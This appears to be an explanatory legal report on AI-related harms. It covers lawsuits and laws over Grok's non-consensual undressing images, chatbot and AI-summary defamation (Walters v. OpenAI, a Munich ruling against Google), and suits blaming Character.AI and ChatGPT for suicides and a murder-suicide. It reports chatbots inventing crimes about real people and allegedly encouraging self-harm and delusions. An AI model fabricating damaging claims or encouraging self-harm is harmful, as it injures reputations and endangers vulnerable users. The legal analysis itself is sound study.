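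In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14 and demanded two days later that xAI stop producing the images. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York that month. xAI countersued in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. Vergnolle notes that claimants in other suits accuse xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and of leaving out standard safeguards. She also cites a *Washington Post* report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which could help claimants prove negligence.

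### Older laws a victim could use

Suppose a friend photographs a nurse on a beach, the nurse posts the picture on X, and a stranger has Grok remove her swimsuit.

Copyright probably belongs to the friend, who took the photograph. If it had been a selfie, the nurse could send X a copyright notice, but she would have to give her full name and address. Few people register their holiday photographs, so she probably could not claim statutory damages.

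Many US states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their name or appearance. It works best against advertisers and merchandise sellers, and the stranger has sold nothing. The nurse has a better argument against xAI, especially after January 9, when people had to pay to use the feature on X. The company could reply that it sells an editing tool, not her likeness.

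American privacy law has a similar problem with fakes. A claim for public disclosure of private facts normally requires a true fact, and the body in Grok's picture is fake. A claim for "false light", which covers offensive false impressions, fits better, but some states do not recognise it. A court may also decide that the picture gave nobody a false impression if everyone can see that Grok made it. English law may help Asato more, because English courts have held that false information can also be private.

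Under data protection law, a recognisable picture of the nurse is personal data, no matter who took the photograph or whether the result is believable. The GDPR and its British equivalent allow her to claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The law can also apply directly to xAI if the company helped decide how her data would be used. xAI may say that the stranger alone made that decision, but Asato's lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. The United States has no general federal data protection law.

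Consumer law mainly protects customers, and the nurse bought nothing from xAI, but public authorities can still enforce it. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "undressing" websites, partly under California's unfair competition law. A similar case against a general chatbot would be harder to bring because a chatbot, unlike those sites, has no single obvious purpose. It would be particularly hard for the FTC, given its reasons for cancelling the Rytr order.

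### How X handled reports in 2024

An experiment showed how much a platform's response could depend on which law a victim cited. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used AI to make 50 realistic nude images of people who did not exist, posted them on X, and then reported them while posing as the people shown.

| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
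|---|---|---|
| Images | 25 | 25 |
| Removed | 25, all within 25 hours | None in 21 days |
| Accounts that posted them | All five temporarily suspended | No action against any of the five |

US copyright law explains much of the difference. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform can avoid paying damages for its users' infringement if it promptly removes material after a valid notice. At the time, no federal law gave X a similar reason to remove non-consensual nudity. The copyright claims may not have been valid, because US law generally does not protect images made without human authorship.

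The experiment covered only one platform, and copyright notices were much less effective elsewhere. *A Law of One’s Own* (2024), a companion study, found that only 4% of the addresses reported in copyright notices about intimate images, across many web hosts, came down within 48 hours. People most often reported small websites, whose operators may have less to fear from a lawsuit.

Since May 19, 2026, platforms in the United States have had 48 hours to remove non-consensual sexual images after a valid request. They face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026). If X ignored 25 valid requests and each counted as a violation, it could owe up to about $1.3 million.

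### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The deadline comes from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act also made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a child. For images of adults, prosecutors must prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it.

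Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies (U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025)). The FTC enforces this duty. Failing to comply counts as breaking an FTC rule, so the agency can seek a civil penalty even for a first violation.

The Act does not let victims sue. They can receive money under it only if prosecutors win a conviction, in which case the court must order the offender to pay restitution. Victims must find and report each image, and report it again if it appears on another site. Li and colleagues note that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, so a platform may act too late even if it meets the deadline.

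Many of Grok's pictures would not qualify for removal. The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 statute, which requires nudity or sexual conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini normally falls outside it. It's also uncertain whether the removal duty covers AI fakes. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that Congress mentioned "digital forgeries" in the criminal part of the Act but not in the part on removal. A court could still find that fakes are covered, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate image.

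The Act requires X, as the platform, to remove a picture on request, but it doesn't require xAI, as the developer, to stop Grok from making another one. Prosecutors could argue that xAI itself published the images, since Grok's account posted them, but they would have to prove that the company did so knowingly. Evidence that it deliberately ignored what was happening might be enough, because courts have sometimes treated "willful blindness" as knowledge.

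### Rights to sue, likeness rights and the EU's ban

Legislators have proposed or adopted several other remedies, which differ in whether they reach the company behind the generator.

| Measure | Status | What it offers | Does it reach the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US right to sue over intimate images | In force since 2022 | Damages or a court order against whoever disclosed the image; may not cover fakes | Unlikely |
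| DEFIANCE Act (US) | Passed the Senate in January 2026; still in a House committee in July | Up to $250,000 from people who make, share or solicit fakes | Probably not |
| NO FAKES Act (US) | Reintroduced in 2026 | A property right in one's voice and appearance | Mainly makers of tools designed for unauthorised replicas, if it keeps its 2025 wording |
| Danish copyright amendment | Proposed in 2025 | A right against the sharing of realistic imitations | Only if it shares the image itself |
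| EU ban on "nudification" systems | Applies from December 2, 2026 | Fines, but no damages for victims | Yes |

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously during the Grok controversy (Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026)). The act would give the nurse a clear claim against the stranger but would not make platforms liable, according to Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*. She would have to identify the stranger, who might be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages.

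Denmark's proposal treats a person's face and voice somewhat like a creative work. Under the government's draft, people could object to realistic digital imitations of themselves even if the images were not sexual, which would include the bikini pictures that the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover. The protection would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. Because the draft targeted sharing, it would not stop someone from making an image in private. In Britain, however, it has been a crime since February 6, 2026 to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one to be created.

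Only the EU ban directly regulates how a developer builds its system. It covers AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such material. It also breaks the rule if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the developer has not put reasonable safeguards in place, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

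A system that digitally undressed strangers in response to a one-line request would probably meet that test. However, the ban came too late to cover the images Grok made in January, and it probably doesn't cover pictures of people in bikinis either.

European politicians disagreed about whether they needed a new rule. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, thought existing laws such as the Digital Services Act were enough (Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*). Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the ban, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a "lacuna in the law". Vergnolle asks whether vigorously enforcing the older rules would be better than adding new ones. The older rules do apply to X, but after ten months there was still no decision on Grok. The Digital Services Act also regulates platforms, so it would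 not cover an undressing app with no social network attached.

### Free-speech objections

American courts may apply their strictest First Amendment test to the TAKE IT DOWN Act because it restricts images according to what they show. The government would then have to prove that the Act serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. The Congressional Research Service notes that the highest courts of six states have upheld state laws against sharing intimate images, mostly under that test. Those laws resemble the Act's criminal part, which exempts matters of public concern. The comparison is less helpful for fakes because a fake doesn't expose anything private, so the government would probably have to emphasise the harm to a person's dignity, reputation and safety rather than a loss of privacy.

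Critics object more strongly to the removal duty, which has no exception for matters of public concern. A platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a penalty of $53,088, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from liability. Platforms therefore have good reason to remove anything doubtful. For example, a politician could report a newsworthy photograph, and the person who posted it would have no right under the Act to challenge its removal. Li, whose experiment supports legal deadlines, also warned that fast removal could cause "collateral damage".

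Supporters can reply that the Act covers a narrow category of images and that a request must be signed and made in good faith. Removing a lawful picture by mistake is also easier to undo than leaving up a nude image that people will remember, because the platform can restore the picture later. Congress could reduce the risk of wrongful removal by giving the person who posted the image a way to appeal, as copyright law does.

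Blocking these edits inside the generator avoids having to judge a disputed image within 48 hours. But it would stop some lawful uses, such as a woman editing nude photographs of herself, because the software cannot easily tell whether the person pictured has consented.

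## False statements about people made by chatbots and search summaries

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. It applies directly to statements an AI system generates, even about people who have never used the system. OpenAI won an early American case in 2025 because the only person known to have read ChatGPT's claim did not believe it, and the man it was about had lost nothing. A year later a Munich court ordered Google to stop publishing false AI summaries about two companies.

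### What a claimant must prove

In the United States, a defamation claimant generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to at least one other person, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm. Courts may presume harm from some statements, such as an accusation of crime. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the likelihood that it was.

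Fault is hard to assess when a chatbot makes a false statement about someone. If a newspaper falsely accuses a mayor of taking bribes, a court can ask what the reporter believed and whom she called to check. A language model produces likely sequences of words and has no beliefs about the mayor for a court to examine, and usually nobody at the company has read the sentence. The claimant therefore has to find fault in what the company's staff did, such as how they tested the system, what they told users about errors and how they handled complaints. Complaints may matter most, because a company that has received one can no longer claim it was unaware of the false statement.

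### Why Walters lost to OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). When he then gave it a link to the document, ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary of an imaginary case in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and worked out within 90 minutes that this was false.

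When Walters sued, OpenAI first argued that ChatGPT's output did not count as publication, but the court refused to dismiss the case and gave no reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

Her first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI warned users about errors, Riehl had received a ChatGPT response stating that it could not read the document, and he knew from experience that its output was sometimes made up. Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and then tells it anyway, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). His comparison has some force, since readers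 cannot use a warning on every answer to identify which answers are wrong. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will keep giving such warnings the same weight once people trust AI more.

Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that the company was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make false statements. She wrote that this standard would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every error "no matter the care it took". Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, but he could not.

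*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that relying on industry practice is a weak test because OpenAI is large enough to set the standard by which courts then judge it. But Walters did not challenge OpenAI's expert. A claimant who could identify a cheap, well-known safeguard that the company had left out might do better.

The last ground was the lack of damage. Walters admitted under questioning that the output had not harmed him, which defeated any presumption of harm. He could not claim punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires. Tedone thinks a similar claim would be hard to win in England, where a statement must have caused, or be likely to cause, serious harm to a person's reputation.

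### The Munich ruling against Google

The German case began with a search for Verlagshaus24, an online shop run by a Munich publishing house. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche", meaning "scam". On January 20, 2026, the search with that word added produced an AI Overview, the summary Google places with its search results. It began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher and its subsidiary to companies they had no connection to, claimed they kept changing names to avoid being traced, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. One of the listed sources, a law firm's article, did not mention either publisher.

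The publishers' lawyer complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyer resubmitted it through Google's online form. A search on February 10 still produced a similar summary.

On May 28, the Munich regional court granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted and rejected all of Google's main defences (LG München I, 2026).

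| Google's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| A search engine is liable only after someone reports an obvious violation | The summaries were Google's own statements. They used their own wording and structure, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages |
| Users know that AI makes mistakes and can check the links | People may take a self-contained answer at face value, as they do a newspaper's front page, and these summaries carried no warning |
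| Customer reviews supported the allegations | Google had to prove damaging factual claims, and unverified complaints about poor service did not do so |
| The disputed text no longer appeared | Google had not given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, and the claims could return |

The judges added that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue over claims that were false but not obviously so, because the owners of the linked websites had never made those claims. Google could have compared its summary with the linked pages without contacting anyone.

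Germany's highest civil court has protected search engines partly because people could not use the internet without them. The Munich judges saw no such need for AI summaries, since ordinary links already let people find information. They also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression, because an algorithm had generated the opinions and nobody at Google held them.

The injunction covers eight allegations about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary. For each violation, Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for its managers. It must also pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers received no compensation because they had asked only for an order to stop.

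They lost on two points. The court found that the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it was true, and they had not shown it was false. The court also refused to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way because, it said, the claim appeared in neither summary. This seems to be a mistake, because the first summary, which the judgment reproduces, ends with almost exactly those words.

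The publishers did not have to prove fault, which is probably the most important difference from *Walters*. A German court can order someone to stop an unlawful statement whether or not they were careless. But damages normally require at least negligence, so a German claimant seeking money would face some of the difficulties that Walters did.

The ruling is provisional, and Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). No decision on an appeal was known by early December 2026.

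Other German courts may not follow Munich. On June 1, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's trade mark and unfair competition claims over AI summaries that recommended cheaper imitations of its scents. The court reasoned that users would understand the text as a summary of other people's websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) considers the Berlin court's view closer to how AI search works. But SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) suggests that the rulings may be compatible, since the Berlin summaries stayed close to linked search results while the Munich ones added false claims. On that view, Google has the least protection when its system generates claims that have no basis in the search results.

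In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had already accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed a surgeon's claim because it found the summary was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

### The GDPR's duty of accuracy

The publishers could not rely on the GDPR, which protects only human beings. Individuals can use it to challenge statements that defamation law may not reach. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. People who complain to a regulator under this rule do not have to show that anyone believed the error or that it damaged their reputation.

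The privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI over false statements about people. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, was about a public figure for whom ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth, an error that would rarely support a defamation suit.

The second came from Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The answer also contained true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model, and to fine the company. A defamation claim might have failed because Holmen had asked the question himself and could not show that anyone else had received the same answer.

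Noyb argues that a general warning about mistakes does not release OpenAI from the duty of accuracy. In *Walters*, by contrast, such warnings helped OpenAI win.

Even if a regulator agrees with noyb, it will be hard to decide what OpenAI must do. A wrong birthday in a database can be replaced, but a language model has no separate field for each fact. Training sets billions of numbers that together affect its answers on every subject, and the model generates a new answer each time. There may never have been a document accusing Holmen of murder, so there may be no false record to delete.

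The further training that OpenAI described to Italy's regulator may correct the answer to one question but not to the same question worded differently. A cruder method is to block a person's name from all answers. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to produce the name Brian Hood. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been imprisoned for bribery. Blocking a name also hides true information and affects everyone else with the same name.

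Another approach is to let the model consult current web pages. ChatGPT stopped repeating the murder story about Holmen after OpenAI gave it web search, though noyb warned that the false information might still be in the model. Search is only a partial solution, since Google's false summaries about the Munich publishers were also based on web pages.

It is also hard to check whether a correction has worked. If a false claim appears in 1% of answers, someone who asks the question 100 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing it.

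Progress on the complaints has been slow. Austria's regulator passed the first one to Ireland, the lead authority for OpenAI under the one-stop-shop rule, and in March 2025 the Irish regulator said it was still handling the complaint. Noyb directed Holmen's complaint at OpenAI's American company, hoping that Norway's regulator could then decide it alone. It is unclear whether either complaint has since led to a decision.

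### Claimants with more to lose

Several other claimants have stronger evidence of harm than Walters had. A Google summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled one of his concerts because of it. His Ontario suit against Google was continuing in June 2026, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026).

In Minnesota, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in 2025 over a false statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result and is seeking at least $110 million. If a court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, the company will need to prove only negligence.

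Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, settled a suit against Meta in August 2025 over its chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the January 6 Capitol riot. He then sued Google over other false accusations, which he says continued after he sent the company several letters demanding that it stop. A court refused to dismiss that case on July 24, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). As a public figure, Starbuck may have to prove actual malice, and his letters could help him show what Google knew.

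Some claimants may never reach a public court. In 2024 a judge in Maryland sent Jeffery Battle's suit against Microsoft to private arbitration. Microsoft's Bing search engine had confused Battle, a veteran and businessman, with a convicted terrorist with almost the same name.

### Would liability improve the answers?

Schneier argues that liability is one of the best ways to make companies invest in accuracy. If Google employed people to write its summaries, it would be liable for their mistakes, and he sees no reason to give it an advantage for using software. He cites tests that found errors in about 10% of AI Overviews, and calculates that this means 16,000 false summaries a second. That figure is too high, because it assumes that every Google search produces a summary. Most errors do not harm anyone's reputation, but even a very low rate of defamatory errors could affect many people.

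The main objection to liability is that companies would withhold useful answers. Cason worried that Walters's theory would prevent any developer, however careful, from operating a chatbot at all. Grünecker warns that treating every answer as the provider's own statement could lead to excessive restrictions. In Munich, Google suggested that liability could make AI search impossible, but the judges noted that it had offered no evidence.

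Suppose a company answers a billion questions about people each year and one answer in a million is defamatory. If each of those 1,000 answers costs the company $50,000 in damages and legal fees, the total is $50 million, or five cents for every answer it gives. If the company earns two cents per answer, it would lose money. It could cut defamatory answers by 80%, which would reduce the cost to one cent per answer, or stop answering questions about people.

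The company might stop giving such answers even when they do more good than harm. If a summary correctly warns 1,000 people about a fraudulent shop, they keep their money, but the company receives almost none of that benefit. Yet it pays for the harm if a summary accuses an honest shop of fraud. It therefore has a reason to block accurate warnings along with false ones, especially about crime or fraud.

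AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, defends the result in *Walters* partly because the ruling rewards developers for warning users and reducing errors. The think tank adds that a newspaper that printed a chatbot's false claim would be easier to sue. Being able to sue a newspaper would not have helped MacIsaac, because the concert organisers relied directly on Google's summary.

One compromise would make companies liable only if they fail to correct a false statement after someone reports it. The Munich judges did not decide whether this would be enough for AI summaries, since the publishers had already complained to Google. Such a rule would let a company offer answers without paying for every unexpected error, and a claimant could prove fault by pointing to the complaint. But people cannot report a false answer they have never seen, and MacIsaac had already lost the concert by the time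 he learned of the one about him.

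## Chatbots blamed for suicides and violence

Families in the United States have sued the companies behind Character.AI and ChatGPT over suicides and killings that they blame on the chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the first widely followed case proceed, partly because she accepted that a chatbot app can be a product with a defective design. The parties later settled. State attorneys general have since sued OpenAI over its assurances that ChatGPT is safe, and Character.AI's developer has filed for bankruptcy.

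### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he spent most of his time on the app talking to chatbots based on *Game of Thrones* characters, and that some conversations were romantic or sexual. He left his school basketball team and did worse in class. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. The app's age rating at the time was 12 and over.

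Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. The defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the suit. In deciding such a request, a judge assumes that the facts the claimant alleges are true and asks whether the law would give her a remedy. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let every claim proceed except the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. She dismissed that claim because the alleged conduct involved no physical contact and was directed at Garcia's son.

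The negligence claim was less straightforward because Florida law does not usually make anyone responsible for preventing another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person, as a hospital does. Conway held that the defendants could still owe a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the risk, partly because Google employees had warned, before the founders left the company, that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words.

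Google was a defendant because Character Technologies' founders had developed an earlier chatbot there, which Google declined to release on safety grounds. Google later supplied the start-up with specialised computing services and, in August 2024, agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license its language model and rehire the founders. Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and had knowingly helped to distribute it. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that Conway inferred Google's knowledge from concerns raised in 2021, at a stage when she could not consider evidence of what Google had done about them since.

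### Product or service?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Courts have long distinguished a physical object from the ideas in it. For example, they generally treat a cookbook's binding as a product, but not its recipes. They have rejected product liability claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* books and over a video game that a mother said had inspired her son's killer.

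Before *Garcia*, courts disagreed about whether apps were products. A California state judge considered Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state allowed product liability claims over particular features of social media platforms. A Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product in a case about a Lyft driver who hit someone, allegedly while distracted by the app.

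Conway similarly treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these design choices.

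The distinction works well for age checks, which have nothing to do with what a chatbot says. It is harder to apply to a character's affectionate manner, because developers choose how to train a model and the training shapes every sentence it produces. If claimants can challenge any answer by criticising the training behind it, Conway's exception for ideas will exclude very little. If they cannot, they may only be able to complain about missing age checks, which would not help the family of an adult. Zane Shamblin, for example, was 23 when he died by suicide. His family blames ChatGPT after its upgrade to the GPT-4o model, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

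Conway's ruling does not bind other courts. The EU's new product liability rules avoid the dispute by expressly covering software, and some American bills would do the same for AI.

### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Its lawyers relied on earlier cases in which families blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on *Dungeons & Dragons*. "The medium makes no difference," one of them wrote, according to Courthouse News. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech in the media, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

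A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so the company relied on its users' right to receive what the characters said. Conway accepted that it could assert that right for them, much as a court had once allowed a beer seller to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she thought the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". It had compared the characters to those in video games, but games are protected because they communicate ideas, and the company had not shown that its characters were similar in that respect.

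Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 case about social media. Barrett had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech, so she left the company free to raise the defence again.

The free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism has some force, because people read chatbot answers for information and ideas. If those answers had no free-speech protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor.

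But free-speech protection would not necessarily defeat a claim like Garcia's. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Michelle Carter's free-speech defence and upheld her manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend, by phone and text message, to kill himself. Carter's case is a closer comparison than Osbourne's because a song is the same for everyone who hears it, while a chatbot replies to one person, who may have just told it that he is thinking of suicide.

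### Raine and the later suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. That allegation could help the Raines show that a safer design was feasible. It also suggests that the threat of copyright damages had influenced ChatGPT's design in a way that the threat of injury claims had not.

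More than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026 (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026). In February, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them so they could be managed together. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026).

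Plaintiffs in these cases bring similar claims. In *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a mother sues over the death of her daughter, Alice. She claims that ChatGPT had a defective design and lacked adequate warnings, and she pleads both claims in strict liability and in negligence. The negligence claims can continue even if a judge decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. She also brings a wrongful death claim, which compensates relatives for their own loss, and a survival action, which pursues claims that Alice could have brought herself.

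Some lawsuits concern violence against other people. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams's estate is suing in state court over her death, and Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court over his.

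OpenAI asked the federal court to wait for the state case, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable. Adams's estate does not need to show that she was a customer, because strict liability has long covered bystanders. Florida's supreme court extended it to them in 1976.

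A court can also act before anyone is physically hurt. That same month, a woman told a San Francisco judge that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Such an order protects only people who already know they are in danger, and the man could still use another company's chatbot.

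### Causation when the user was already at risk

OpenAI's main answer to the Raines is that their son's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions, as Kang reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025). The company says he broke its terms of use, got around its safeguards and had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. It also says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines and people he trusted. His parents allege that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before he died.

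Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act for which no one else was legally responsible. They made exceptions, for instance where the defendant had custody of the person or had caused a mental state in which the person could not control the impulse. A claimant whose case fits an exception, or who persuades a court to relax the rule, need not show that the chatbot was the only cause. In California, it is generally enough that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm.

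A user's earlier illness also does not automatically excuse the company, because a defendant is normally liable for the full injury even if the person was unusually vulnerable. Someone who carelessly knocks over a man with brittle bones is liable for all his fractures. Misuse is a weak defence if the company could have expected it, and OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week discussed suicidal plans or intentions with ChatGPT.

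That figure also helps OpenAI. Among so many people at risk, some would die by suicide whatever the chatbot said, and a few of them would have used it shortly beforehand. The claimant has to show that this death would probably not have happened but for what the chatbot said.

Suppose that among 100,000 teenagers with similar histories, 40 would die by suicide in a year without access to a chatbot and 60 would die with it. The chatbot would be responsible for 20 deaths, a third of the total. A claimant normally has to prove that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death. On statistics alone, all 60 families would lose, including the 20 whose claims were correct. Statistics alone would meet that standard only if more than 80 teenagers died, over double the original rate.

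Claimants therefore need evidence about the individual. Chatbot cases can supply much more of it than most suicide cases against schools or employers, because a stored conversation records what the user disclosed, how the system replied and whether the user's plans changed afterwards. But the same record can contain both a harmful answer and a hundred referrals to a crisis line, and it cannot show what the user would have done without the chatbot.

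A claim about missing warnings raises a different causal question: whether a warning would have prevented the harm. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway found this enough for the claim to proceed. The argument is weaker for adults, who may have nobody in a position to stop them. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. OpenAI could question whether he would have heeded a warning in that condition, but he can testify about that himself, which is impossible in cases where the user died.

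### How far product liability has closed the gap

These suits are the best evidence that existing law can deal with harm caused by what AI systems do. In 2024, Cheong and colleagues assessed hypothetical AI harms and rated no legal claim better than a "maybe". A year later, federal judge Conway let almost all of Garcia's claims proceed. She needed no AI statute, because she applied ordinary Florida tort law and relied on cases about other apps.

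The suits also seem to have made products safer before any verdict. OpenAI published plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued and introduced parental controls the following month. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. Public criticism and pressure from regulators probably also contributed to these changes.

Conway decided only that Garcia could try to prove her case. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury considered whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and the court dismissed the case that October. The settlement terms are not public. The case showed other developers that such a claim can be expensive, but it did not establish which safeguards would have been enough to avoid liability.

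Product liability has made it much easier to bring a lawsuit over death or serious injury, but it has done less to help plaintiffs prove their claims. *Garcia* is also of little help to someone whom a chatbot has harmed only financially, because product liability generally does not cover pure economic loss.

### The states' suits over safety claims

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan, the state's complaint describes ChatGPT as a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. On October 14, the attorneys general of eight more states sued, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied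 that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

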